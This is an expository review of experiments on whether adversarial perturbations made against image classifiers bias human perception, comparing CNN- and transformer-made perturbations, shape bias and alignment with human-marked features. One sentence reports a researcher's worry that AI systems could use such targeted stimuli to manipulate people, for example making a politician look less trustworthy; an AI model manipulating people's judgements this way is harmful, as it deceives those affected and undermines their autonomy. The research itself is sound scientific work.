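Veerabadran and colleagues tested such faint perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, and gave participants no time limit. The perturbations had to transfer as widely as possible to affect people.

The attack targeted six ImageNet classifiers together by averaging their logits, the scores each model produces before converting them into probabilities. A perturbation then has to raise the average score, which favours patterns that several models respond to.

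They also merged ImageNet's narrow categories into familiar ones. ImageNet has 120 classes for breeds of dog, and most people could not tell many of them apart. If Sᵢ is the average score for ImageNet class i, the score for a broad class c is

S_c = log Σ(i in c) exp(Sᵢ) − log Σ(j not in c) exp(Sⱼ)

This score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture belongs to c. If all the dog classes together have a probability of 5%, the score is log(0.05/0.95), or −2.9, and at 95% it is +2.9. The attack can raise the score with features of any breed.

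The researchers searched for perturbations using iterated FGSM with clipping. At each step, they also applied a random transformation to the picture, rotating it by up to 30 degrees, shrinking it to as little as half its width, and shifting it by up to a quarter of its width. They did this to make the perturbations work at different viewing distances and angles. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions would fail under most of these transformations, so the search tends to find patterns that survive them. The stimuli therefore differ from images perturbed by plain PGD on one network, and the results may not carry over to such images.

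The models also had a blurring layer to imitate the eye. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected from example pictures that this layer was important, but Veerabadran and colleagues did not detect a reliably strong increase in the perturbations' effect on people when the layer was included.

### Comparing two copies of one photograph

In Experiments 2 to 4, people recruited online saw two nearly identical versions of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so the object gave no reason to choose one over the other. The pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered. Each person completed 96 test trials and eight attention checks with obvious answers.

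The perceptual bias in the table is how often people chose the expected picture, in percentage points above 50%. Partial η² is 0 if there is no bias and approaches 1 as the bias becomes large relative to the variation between people.

| Experiment | People | What they compared | Bias, 95% confidence interval | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 | 0.29 |
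| 3 | 396 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 389 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 | 0.25 |

This section uses cats as the example class. Experiments 2 and 3 also used dogs, birds and bottles, with about 100 people for each class. Experiment 4 used four pairs: cat and truck, dog and bottle, sheep and chair, and elephant and clock. For each pair, the researchers drew equal numbers of ImageNet classes for the two targets, because ImageNet has only 7 classes of bottle but 120 of dog.

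Experiment 2 uses the most natural question, without the brief viewing or heavy perturbations of Experiment 1. But a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the photograph, or less cat-like by blurring it.

Experiment 3 deals with this by using photographs of other things, since sharpening a vase should not make it look more like a cat. The flipped control also matches the perturbation's size and statistics. A left-right flip is a stricter control than an upside-down one because the two sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than its top and bottom. Perturbations of equal size can still differ in visibility, and in a separate test people found the unflipped versions more distorted. People might therefore have picked whichever picture looked more distorted, but Veerabadran and colleagues report that judgements of distortion did not account for the choices.

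The design of Experiment 4 rules out that strategy. Each person saw pairs of pictures, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and was asked to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always chose the more distorted picture would be right for one question and wrong for the other, averaging 50%. But people had to decide, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. This question makes little sense, and they may have understood it in different ways.

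The bias was above chance for every class in all three experiments and grew with the perturbation budget. Across pictures, it correlated weakly with the outputs of a model not used in the attack, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. Each picture received only about two dozen judgements, and the resulting noise would lower the correlations. The bias did not come from a few unusual pictures, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the data. These checks, and the fact that the three designs had different weaknesses, make a real effect much more likely than an artefact.

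### How large is the effect?

With perturbations of two grey levels, the bias was small but reliable, with a Cohen's d between 0.18 and 0.20 in each experiment. In Experiment 4, people chose the suggested picture on 52% of trials. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

A simple model puts these two figures on a common scale. Suppose the perturbation determines the answer on a fraction q of trials and the observer guesses on the rest. The observer then chooses the suggested picture on q + (1 − q)/2 of trials. For people, 52% corresponds to a q of 4%, or one trial in 25. For the network, q is 71%.

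A bias this small is visible only in averages. If the 96 trials were divided equally among the four budgets, each person judged 24 pairs with the budget of two grey levels. Guessing on 24 trials gives scores with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. One person would need about 2,500 trials for a 2-point bias to equal two standard errors.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, so they did not experience the effect as seeing a cat. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said the bias was 2 to 3% for perturbations of two grey levels. He also asked the audience to vote on a pair of pictures and saw about 50% more hands for the one perturbed towards "cat". That would be a split of roughly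 60 to 40, but he tested only one pair, and people could see each other's hands.

Sohl-Dickstein worries that AI systems could one day use targeted stimuli to manipulate people. Elsayed and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. The experiments covered only animals, vegetables and everyday objects, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether perturbations can influence judgements such as trust.

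### Why people still name the right object

People made relatively few errors when classifying single perturbed pictures, even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. They can name pictures almost perfectly and still be biased when comparing them, because the perturbation competes with different information in each task.

Suppose an observer's judgements contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation adds 0.05 units of evidence for "cat". Asked which of two otherwise equal images of a vase looks more like a cat, the observer picks the perturbed one 52% of the time. In a naming task, the evidence for "vase" might exceed the evidence for "cat" by 4 units. The perturbation then raises the rate of "cat" answers from about 3.2 to 3.9 in 100,000, a difference that no experiment of ordinary size could detect. Showing a picture for 63 milliseconds reduces the gap in evidence,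 so a perturbation is more likely to change the response.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured misclassification directly by showing people each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and asking them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 did not shift answers towards the target class at any L2 norm up to 30. A norm of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 grey levels per pixel value. The result is compatible with a small bias in paired comparisons, because people could still name the original animal. The perturbations also came from a single network, without the random transformations that Veerabadran and colleagues used.

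Perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 made people choose the target class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The size of the change can't explain this. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random perturbations begin to impair recognition at a norm of about 30. Perturbations can evidently make people misclassify a photograph, but those from standard models rarely do in these studies.

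Being biased by a perturbation is also different from detecting it. Redgrave and Czajka's observers did poorly at spotting changes of two grey levels, yet changes of that size biased choices in Experiments 2 to 4. This suggests that a perturbation can influence people who would not notice it, although the two studies used different photographs and different people. Conversely, people could see the perturbations of 32 grey levels and still told cats from dogs on most trials when they had enough time.

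### Newer experiments

Several later studies produced larger effects by changing the stimuli. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks can fool people even when they have plenty of time. *L-WISE* (2024) used an adversarially trained model to push pictures towards their correct class rather than away from it. People then classified animals more accurately, and the gain increased with the perturbation budget.

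In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested images with no dominant object. They used a diffusion model, which builds an image gradually out of noise, to draw handwritten digits on the boundary between two classes. In one version, they steered each image so that one classifier would read it as a 3, say, and another as a 7. People then named the digit, choosing from 0 to 9. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, which left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images.

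For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People often disagreed about which one, as the researchers intended. But the networks' uncertainty did not predict human disagreement well. For one CNN, VGG, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08, though it rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the network further on people's answers. All the images lay near a boundary for some model, and this narrow range would lower the initial correlation. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a network's boundaries coincide with people's unless the network has learned from human responses.

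Wei and colleagues then tried to steer individual people's answers. In the laboratory, they trained a separate model on each of 18 people's answers to about 500 images, then generated new digits meant to make two particular people give different answers. The two people split between the intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set. When they did split, each person gave the answer planned for them about 12 points more often.

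These digits had no original photograph and no perturbation budget, so they show how models can exploit ambiguity already in an image. They do not test whether a faint change can bias how people judge a clear image. None of the newer studies repeats the paired comparisons with perturbations of two grey levels, and the evidence for a bias at that size still seems to come from one team.

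## Do people respond more to perturbations made with transformers?

Experiments 2 to 4 used perturbations made with six classifiers at once, so they could not show whether the source architecture matters. Veerabadran and colleagues then compared perturbations made with CNNs and with transformers in two ways, and the results lean towards people responding more to the transformer-made ones. When people judged the two kinds in separate tests, the difference was too small to establish. When they saw one of each side by side, they clearly favoured the one made with transformers. One might expect the opposite, because the design of CNNs borrows from the visual cortex, while self-attention comes from language models.

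### The source models

The convolutional source was an ensemble of two BiT ResNets, with 101 and 200 layers. The self-attention source was an ensemble of ViT-L/16, with 16-pixel patches, and the smaller ViT-B/32, with 32-pixel patches. As before, the attack averaged the models' scores. All four models were trained first on Google's private collection of about 300 million images and then on ImageNet. The convolutional source reached 86.3% accuracy on ImageNet and the self-attention source 86.6%, so neither training data nor accuracy is likely to explain a difference in how people respond.

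### Separate tests

For the first comparison, Veerabadran and colleagues ran two versions of Experiment 4, one with perturbations from CNNs and one with perturbations from ViTs. People again saw two versions of one photograph, both perturbed using the same source, for example one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose the version that matched the question on 51.5% of trials with the CNNs and 52.5% with the ViTs. Both figures are reliably above chance (Cohen's d = 0.20 and 0.31), but the one-point difference between them is not reliable (p = 0.062, 95% confidence interval 0 to 2 points).

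This result doesn't show that the two architectures affect people equally. The test statistics imply that about 380 people took part. At that level of precision, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point would require about 850 people.

Both biases were also well below the 5 to 7 points in the original Experiment 4. If the perturbation sizes were the same, replacing that experiment's six models with two changed people's responses more than switching between CNNs and ViTs did.

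### Side by side

In Experiment 5, 396 participants compared two versions of a photograph, both perturbed towards the same class by up to 16 grey levels, one with the CNNs and the other with the ViTs. Each participant answered questions about one class, such as "Which image looks more cat-like?", and about 100 people answered for each of the four classes (cats, dogs, birds and bottles). They chose the ViT-made version more often, with a Cohen's d of 0.91.

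The article plots the average share of choices that went to the ViT-made version but doesn't state the number. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 13 points. If these are points above 50%, as in the separate tests, the average is about 61 or 62%.

A d of 0.91 seems larger than that because it measures the average preference relative to how much people varied. If individual scores follow a bell curve, about four in five people chose the ViT-made version more than half the time. Most of them would still have chosen the CNN-made version on many trials.

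### Why the two tests can disagree

In the separate tests, both pictures on the screen came from the same models. If ViT perturbations are generally easier to notice, that would be true of both the cat version and the truck version, and so would give no reason to choose one over the other. In Experiment 5, the pictures came from different models and the question always concerned the same class. Someone who picked the picture with more visible structure could consistently favour the ViTs without detecting anything cat-like.

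We can estimate how much of the preference the separate tests predict. Suppose people choose whichever picture seems more cat-like, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each comparison. The 52.5% choice rate for ViT-made pictures then corresponds to a lead of 0.063 for the cat version over the truck version, and the 51.5% rate for CNN-made pictures corresponds to a lead of 0.038. If only this class-specific evidence mattered in Experiment 5, the ViT-made picture would lead the CNN-made one by 0.025, and people would choose it 51% of the time.

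The separate tests may have averaged over smaller perturbations, as the original Experiment 4 did, and the bias grows with perturbation size. Tripling both biases to allow for this raises the prediction only to 53%. Tripling is generous, since the bias in Experiment 4 was 2 points at the smallest size and about 6 on average. If the true difference in the separate tests was 2 points, the top of its confidence interval, tripling the biases gives a prediction of 56%.

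The observed 61 or 62% is higher than any of these. The calculation is rough, and the experiments differed in other ways. For example, the pictures were 384 pixels wide in Experiment 5 and 256 in Experiment 4. But the calculation suggests that much of the preference comes from something that the separate tests cancel out.

Asking a mismatched question would help separate the two components. Experimenters could perturb both pictures towards "truck", one with each source, and ask which looks more cat-like. If people still chose the ViT-made picture about 60% of the time, their preference would depend little on the suggested class.

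### From shape bias to edges

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that human vision represents images more as self-attention models do. Their explanation has three steps:

1. The ViTs rely more on shape. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, their shape bias was 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for the CNNs.
2. Fooling a model that relies on shape takes changes to outlines, so the ViTs' perturbations contain more edges.
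3. People also recognise objects largely by shape, so they respond to these edges. The more a pair of perturbations differed in edges, the more people tended to prefer the one with more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.16.

They measured edges in the perturbation without the photograph. They first applied a bilateral filter, which smooths out faint noise but keeps sharp steps by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar value. A Canny edge detector then traced thin lines along the sharpest remaining changes. The perturbation's edge strength is the number of pixel-length pieces in these lines. It was higher for the ViTs, with a Cohen's d of 0.68.

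In example pictures, the ViT perturbations also seemed to follow the edges of objects in the photograph. The edge count can't confirm this because it doesn't include the photograph. Adversarial alignment is a more direct measure because it compares where a perturbation changes an image with where people find the identifying features.

### How much of the preference could edges explain?

A correlation of 0.16 is weak: if we split the pairs at the median edge difference, we would expect about 55% of those in the upper half to show an above-median preference for the ViTs, compared with 50% if edge difference and preference were unrelated. Noise in people's answers is probably not the main reason the correlation is weak, because the statistics imply about 415 pairs, and so roughly 90 judgements per pair, far more than the two dozen or so in the earlier experiments.

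The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much edges contribute to the overall preference. The average edge difference between the ViT and CNN perturbations was about 0.48 times the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. If preference rises linearly with edge difference, making the edges equal would lower the average preference by 0.16 × 0.48, or about 0.08 standard deviations. Even if the share of ViT choices varied widely across pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 points, equal edges would remove only about 1.5 of the 11 or 12 points.

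This could be an underestimate, because edge strength is a crude measure of the structure that people notice, and errors in it weaken the correlation. But the measured edges explain little of the preference, and the correlation may not be causal, since some photographs or target classes may lead to both more edges and a stronger preference. A better test would be to change the edges directly, for example by smoothing the ViT perturbations until their edge strength matches that of the CNN perturbations, and then ask people again.

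### Could the edges be patch borders?

Plain PGD on a ViT can leave visible jumps at the borders between patches, and an edge detector would count them. In a picture 384 pixels wide, ViT-L/16 has 23 internal borders in each direction. All the borders of ViT-B/32 fall on the same lines. The full grid has a length of

46 × 384 = 17,664 pixels

or 12% of the number of pixels in the picture.

Veerabadran and colleagues describe edge strength as a count but report a difference of 0.01 to 0.02 between the sources. If these figures are shares of all pixels, the ViT perturbations had about 1,500 to 2,900 more edge pieces. Visible borders along a twelfth to a sixth of the grid would be enough to account for that.

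However, the attack's random rotations, shrinking and shifts make a regular grid less likely because they moved the patch borders to different parts of the photograph at each step. Most of the jumps should average out over many steps, but some traces might survive if the attack took only a few. Counting how many edges lie on lines 16 pixels apart would show whether a regular grid remains.

The edge count may also depend on how coarse the pattern is. Bilateral filtering removes much of the faint, fine-grained noise but leaves larger areas of light and dark, whose borders the detector traces. CNN perturbations usually contain more fine detail, so filtering could remove more of their structure. Caro and colleagues also found that larger input patches go with coarser perturbations, and one of the two models in the self-attention source is ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches. The difference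 in edge strength could therefore partly reflect spatial frequency rather than attention to outlines.

### Was visibility matched?

Both perturbations had the same limit of 16 grey levels. Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible difference in luminance or contrast between the ViT-made and CNN-made pictures. People are therefore unlikely to have simply preferred brighter or higher-contrast pictures.

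Perturbations with equal contrast can still differ in visibility, because the pattern matters too, as Zhao and colleagues' comparison of four attacks suggested. The task may have encouraged people to choose the more visible pattern. The experimenters told participants that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. People asked which of two omelette images looks more like a cat may well choose the one with something odd in it.

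Visible distortion did not account for people's choices in Experiment 3, which is some evidence that it does not explain the preference for ViTs either. But both perturbations in that experiment came from the same models, and the main article describes no similar test for Experiment 5. Another group could judge which picture in each pair looks more altered. If the preference for ViTs remained among pairs that look equally altered, visibility would be a much less likely cause.

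### What the shape-bias figures mean

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Any other answer is excluded.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 96% for people and about 20 to 30% for most models. If the figures are comparable, the ViTs in Experiment 5 close only about a tenth of the gap between the CNNs and people. The 2023 paper's model, a much larger ViT trained on 4 billion images, reached 87%.

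Shape bias is a ratio, so it can also rise when a model gets no better at recognising shapes. Suppose the CNNs gave 417 shape answers and 583 texture answers, for a shape bias of 41.7%. A model with the same 417 shape answers but only 472 texture answers would score 46.9%. The ViTs' higher figure could therefore mean only that they recognise textures less often.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show this problem in practice in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Lowering the numerical precision of ResNets raised their shape bias on the usual test pictures. But on a new set of clearer pictures, with separate scores for shape and texture, the same networks became worse at recognising both.

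They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in each set. For the usual pictures, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. People may therefore have preferred shape on this test partly because they could hardly recognise the textures.

The ranking of models can also change with the measure. Swin was more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT on the new pictures, but showed a weaker preference for shape on the usual test. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute Swin's greater sensitivity to the way it combines local features into larger ones. Their explanation makes it harder to credit global attention for shape recognition.

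Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question the usual contrast more directly. They suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn, instead of making the cues compete, and found that CNNs rely mainly on local shape features. Modern training and newer architectures, including ViTs and ConvNeXt, reduced this reliance. Short stretches of outline are local shape features, so changing edges should also help an attack on a CNN. The second step of Veerabadran and colleagues' explanation therefore doesn't follow from shape bias alone.

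### Does more shape bias make a model more human-like?

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* compared people's errors with those of a BiT ResNet and several ViTs on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The ViTs had a higher shape bias and matched people more closely in which pictures they got wrong. But the ResNet was closer to people in what it mistook each object for, across all 240 possible confusions between 16 categories.

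The researchers then trained the smallest ViT and the ResNet further on images with changes such as blur, noise and colour distortion. Shape bias rose in both models, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's, and the ViT's similarity to people did not change significantly.

Borji found another case in which a ViT's supposed preference for shape did not help it. The large perturbations in that study were made to preserve one CNN's label, and they destroyed an object's texture but left its edges largely intact. After adjusting for accuracy on ordinary images, Borji found that the ViT kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its accuracy than a second CNN at all but the smallest distances, even though earlier work had described ViTs as favouring shape. The ViT was very small, so this is weak evidence about the models in Experiment 5.

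A more direct test would vary shape bias and keep the architecture fixed. Training a CNN on pictures with misleading textures can give it a shape bias almost as high as people's. If shape bias causes the preference, people should favour perturbations made with that network over those made with the same CNN trained on ordinary pictures.

### One ensemble for each architecture

Experiment 5 had 396 participants but compared only one ensemble of CNNs with one of ViTs. With that many participants, the preference is very likely real for these two ensembles, but the experiment can't show how other CNNs and ViTs would compare. Any two ensembles are likely to differ somewhat, so even if architecture made no difference, the ViTs would come out ahead half the time.

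Testing even a few more ensembles would help distinguish a real difference from chance. With three independent ensembles of each kind, all three ViT ensembles would rank above all three CNN ensembles only one time in 20 if the two kinds did not differ.

The ensembles also differed in ways other than attention, including their first layers and normalisation methods. The two ViTs had different patch sizes, whereas the two ResNets differed mainly in depth. An attack that has to fool two less similar models may find patterns that more systems respond to, including human vision. This might also help explain why the six classifiers in the original Experiment 4 produced a larger bias than either pair.

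It would be useful to also test perturbations made with ConvNeXt, which uses patches but not attention. If people preferred these over ResNet perturbations as strongly as they prefer ViT perturbations, attention would probably not be the cause of the preference.

Training can have a much larger effect than the architecture difference in Experiment 5. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training alone determined whether a ResNet-50's perturbations could make people name the target class. The ensembles in Experiment 5 were trained on the same images, but other parts of their training may have differed.

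### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Experiment 5 with newer models. Related studies give little reason to expect a general advantage for transformers. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that ViTs initially seemed to match human behaviour better than CNNs, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included only recent architectures. The paper suggests that many older CNNs benefit less from large amounts of data.

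Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared two CNNs and two transformers, all trained on perturbed images to resist attack. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels and rated their confidence, and each picture received ten judgements.

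The table shows how well each model matched people on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The last column also accounts for how strongly the model and the person favoured their answers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

| Model | Type | Same choice as people (%) | Match including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 51.3 | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 50.8 | 0.148 |
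| Swin-L | Transformer | 49.3 | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 48.6 | 0.021 |

All four models agreed with people's choices at close to chance, while the majority vote of other people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. On the measure that includes confidence, only the two CNNs did reliably better than chance, though the differences between models were not significant. On pictures designed for other models, agreement with people rose to between 65% and 72%, and both CNNs matched people significantly better than both transformers when confidence was included.

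Experiment 5 would lead us to expect the opposite if transformers' vision were generally more like people's. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Reznik and colleagues generated whole pictures instead of adding faint perturbations to photographs. They also do not attribute the differences to architecture, because they used existing models that were not trained identically. For instance, the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the other three.

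## Do perturbations fall on the features people use to recognise objects?

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured how well perturbations from 283 models match the parts of an object that people rely on to recognise it. CNN perturbations matched those parts better than transformer perturbations did. An edge count like the one in Experiment 5 doesn't measure this match. The finding doesn't contradict people's preference for ViT perturbations, because the two results concern different properties.

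### How people marked the important parts

The measurement relies on ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player sees an ImageNet photograph with the object's name above it and paints 14-pixel-wide squares over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A CNN receives only the painted parts, slightly enlarged, and classifies the object from them. The round ends when the correct label is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earn more points.

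The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, about 2.4 per photograph. They usually marked the faces of animals and the wheels, engines or cockpits of vehicles.

To check that these parts matter, the researchers revealed only some of a photograph's pixels and gave people about half a second to decide whether it showed an animal. People reached their best accuracy when they could see 40% of the marked area, or 6% of the whole photograph. A second group saw the parts that most attract attention when people look at a picture without a task, and reached their best accuracy only when they could see the whole photograph. The marked parts are therefore enough for quick recognition, although people may use other parts too.

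### Separating size from location

Linsley, Feng and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs, each from a different ImageNet category, and accepted any wrong label. For each photograph and model, they used a binary search to find the smallest L2 budget at which PGD succeeded. If a budget of 5 works, for example, the search tries 2.5, and if that fails, it tries 3.75. They then calculated two averages for each model:

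- **Perturbation tolerance** is the average L2 norm of these smallest successful perturbations.
- **Adversarial alignment** is the average rank correlation between the perturbation and the ClickMe map. It is high if the pixels that the perturbation changes most are also the ones that players marked most often.

Doubling a perturbation doubles its norm but keeps the pixels in the same order from most to least changed, so alignment depends only on where the changes are. A negative alignment means the perturbation falls mainly on parts that players didn't mark.

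Even people's maps don't agree perfectly with each other. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) repeatedly split the players into two random halves and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps.

### Larger perturbations, but less aligned

The 283 models included 127 CNNs and 123 transformers with ordinary training. It took larger perturbations to fool the transformers, but the CNNs' perturbations aligned better with the features people use. Judging by the test statistics, the gap in alignment was about twice the gap in tolerance, relative to the variation between models. The transformers included designs such as Swin and XCiT, so the result isn't limited to plain ViTs. But many of the models are closely related (28 are versions of XCiT), so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

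More accurate models had larger but less aligned perturbations. Across models, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70 for tolerance and −0.53 for alignment. The most accurate model, a very large transformer called EVA, classified 89.6% of images correctly and had an alignment of −0.15. Its perturbations mainly changed the background. MixNet-L, a CNN with 79.0% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

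EVA and MixNet-L differ in size and training data as well as architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. Fel and colleagues had already found a similar decline among CNNs, using the models' gradients instead of finished perturbations. They expressed each model's correlation with the ClickMe maps as a percentage of the 0.66 agreement between people. The best-aligned of their 84 models, the CNN DenseNet-121, reached 38%. ConvNeXt, which had the highest accuracy (85.8%), reached 22%. A highly accurate model can therefore be poorly aligned even if it doesn't use attention.

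### Does the attack find the smallest perturbation?

The attack used only three steps of PGD at each perturbation budget, so it may have missed smaller perturbations and made the models look more tolerant than they are. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and reported that attacks are commonly given about 1,000 steps. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks found, with 100% as a perfect score. On CIFAR-10, the best L2 attacks scored 92.9% and a single-step attack scored 37.9%. A three-step attack, which the study didn't test, would probably score somewhere between.

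If three steps overestimate every model's tolerance by a similar factor, the ranking of models is still correct. Linsley and colleagues checked the ranking by running Carlini and Wagner's attack on 50 CNNs and 50 transformers, using 100 images. The rank correlation between the two attacks' results was 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment, so the choice of attack affected the alignment ranking less.

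More attack steps also seem unlikely to eliminate the transformers' lead in tolerance. When Shao and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps, the loss of a small ViT levelled off well below that of ResNet-18, although this comparison involved only those two models.

Two other features of the method could exaggerate the link between accuracy and tolerance. The published algorithm does not exclude photographs that a model already misclassifies, and for these the search shrinks the perturbation to almost nothing. If EVA and MixNet-L were equally tolerant on the photographs they classify correctly, EVA's average tolerance would still be about 13% higher, because it classifies more photographs correctly.

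Image size also affects the L2 norm. EVA takes images 336 pixels wide, whereas many models take images 224 pixels wide, and enlarging a perturbed image from 224 to 336 pixels raises the L2 norm by half. If more accurate models tend to take larger images, some of the correlation of 0.70 may reflect image size. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixel values would correct for this.

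### Can the shape of the pattern lower the score?

ClickMe maps are fairly smooth because players painted them in squares and the researchers averaged the results. Perturbations are much more uneven, and this unevenness lowers a pixel-by-pixel correlation with the maps even when the perturbation falls on the regions players painted.

Suppose players marked half of an image, and a perturbation changes pixels by an average of 2 grey levels in that half and 1 in the other. If all pixels within each half change by the same amount, the ordinary correlation between the changes and the map of marked pixels is 1. If the changes within each half vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation drops to 0.45, although the marked half still receives two-thirds of the total change.

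Averaging the changes over squares of 16 by 16 pixels would raise the correlation to 0.99, but only if neighbouring pixels vary independently. If the pixels within a patch vary together, as they may in a ViT perturbation, averaging over each patch leaves most of the unevenness in place. A ViT could therefore score poorly partly because its perturbation is blocky.

CNNs have a similar problem at a finer scale. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found in *Saliency Strikes Back* that max-pooling, a step near the start of a ResNet, adds high-frequency artefacts to a network's gradients. Removing high frequencies made gradient-based maps better at identifying the pixels that affect the model's output, and the best cut-off depended on the architecture. They didn't compare the filtered gradients with ClickMe maps, so it is unclear whether unevenness lowers the scores of CNNs or transformers more.

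*Adversarial Alignment* does not describe smoothing the perturbations before the comparison. Repeating the analysis with several amounts of blur would show whether the ranking depends on the perturbations' texture. If CNNs led at every level of blur, their lead would have to come from where the perturbations fall.

### Could a bias towards the centre explain the gap?

Players tend to mark the middle of a photograph, because that is usually where the object is. Fel and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing each photograph's ClickMe map with the average of all the maps. Only 42 of their 84 models predicted the important parts better than this average map, which is the same for every photograph.

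This could favour CNNs, because Gu and colleagues found ResNets most vulnerable near the centre of the image, while Deng and Zhou found ViTs more sensitive towards the edge. These differences would raise alignment for CNNs and lower it for ViTs even if the perturbations didn't follow the object in either case.

Linsley and colleagues report no control for centre bias in their analysis of perturbations. They could control for it by subtracting the average ClickMe map from each individual map before calculating the correlation, or by using only photographs with the object away from the centre.

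### Training models to use the marked parts

Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmonizer, a training method that pushes a model's gradients to match ClickMe maps while the model learns to classify images. It minimises

λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + CE + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g is the map of the model's gradients and φ is the ClickMe map. Pᵢ produces progressively blurrier and smaller copies of each map, so the maps have to match in broad layout and in detail. The function z rescales each copy to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the strength of the gradients doesn't matter. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only areas of above-average importance count. CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the last term keeps the model's weights θ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

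Harmonizing a ViT-B/16 raised its alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4%. In *Adversarial Alignment*, six harmonized versions of a small ConvNeXt reached 71.1% to 74.5%, while a harmonized ResNet-50 reached 45.0%. A transformer and a convolutional model can therefore reach almost the same alignment, so attention doesn't make the low scores of ordinary ViTs inevitable.

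Attacks on harmonized models also needed larger perturbations, which were better aligned with the features people use than those for any other model in the study. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the photograph almost unchanged. The harmonized ResNet-50 had a lower average tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.69 versus 23.95) but was 14% more accurate. Both tolerances exceed the search's stated upper limit of 10, so their units are unclear and only the comparison is informative.

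The improvement in adversarial alignment is partly expected from the training method. PGD follows the gradient, and after three steps a perturbation probably still resembles it closely, so a model whose gradients match ClickMe maps should have perturbations that match them too. But the test photographs weren't in the training set, so the model did learn something general about where the important parts are.

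Fel and colleagues obtained more independent evidence using partly hidden photographs. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the important parts and measured how quickly accuracy rose for people and for models. The harmonized ViT's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary ViT's, although its training had not required this.

Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on harmonized models are more likely to affect people too, which would make the attacks less useful to an attacker. They didn't show the perturbed images to people. People might notice that a face is distorted and still recognise it easily, so the claim needs a direct test.

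### Why both findings can hold

Adversarial alignment measures where a perturbation changes the original object. In the preference experiment, people judged which of two perturbed pictures looked more like a different class. Suppose someone perturbs a photograph of a vase to make it look like a cat. Adding a faint pair of ears to the plain wall behind the vase may make the picture look cat-like, even though the perturbation has low alignment, while noise scattered over the vase's neck and handle has high alignment but needn't resemble a cat.

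The studies also used different attacks:

| | Linsley and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | A chosen class |
| Size | The smallest that succeeded | Up to 16 grey levels |
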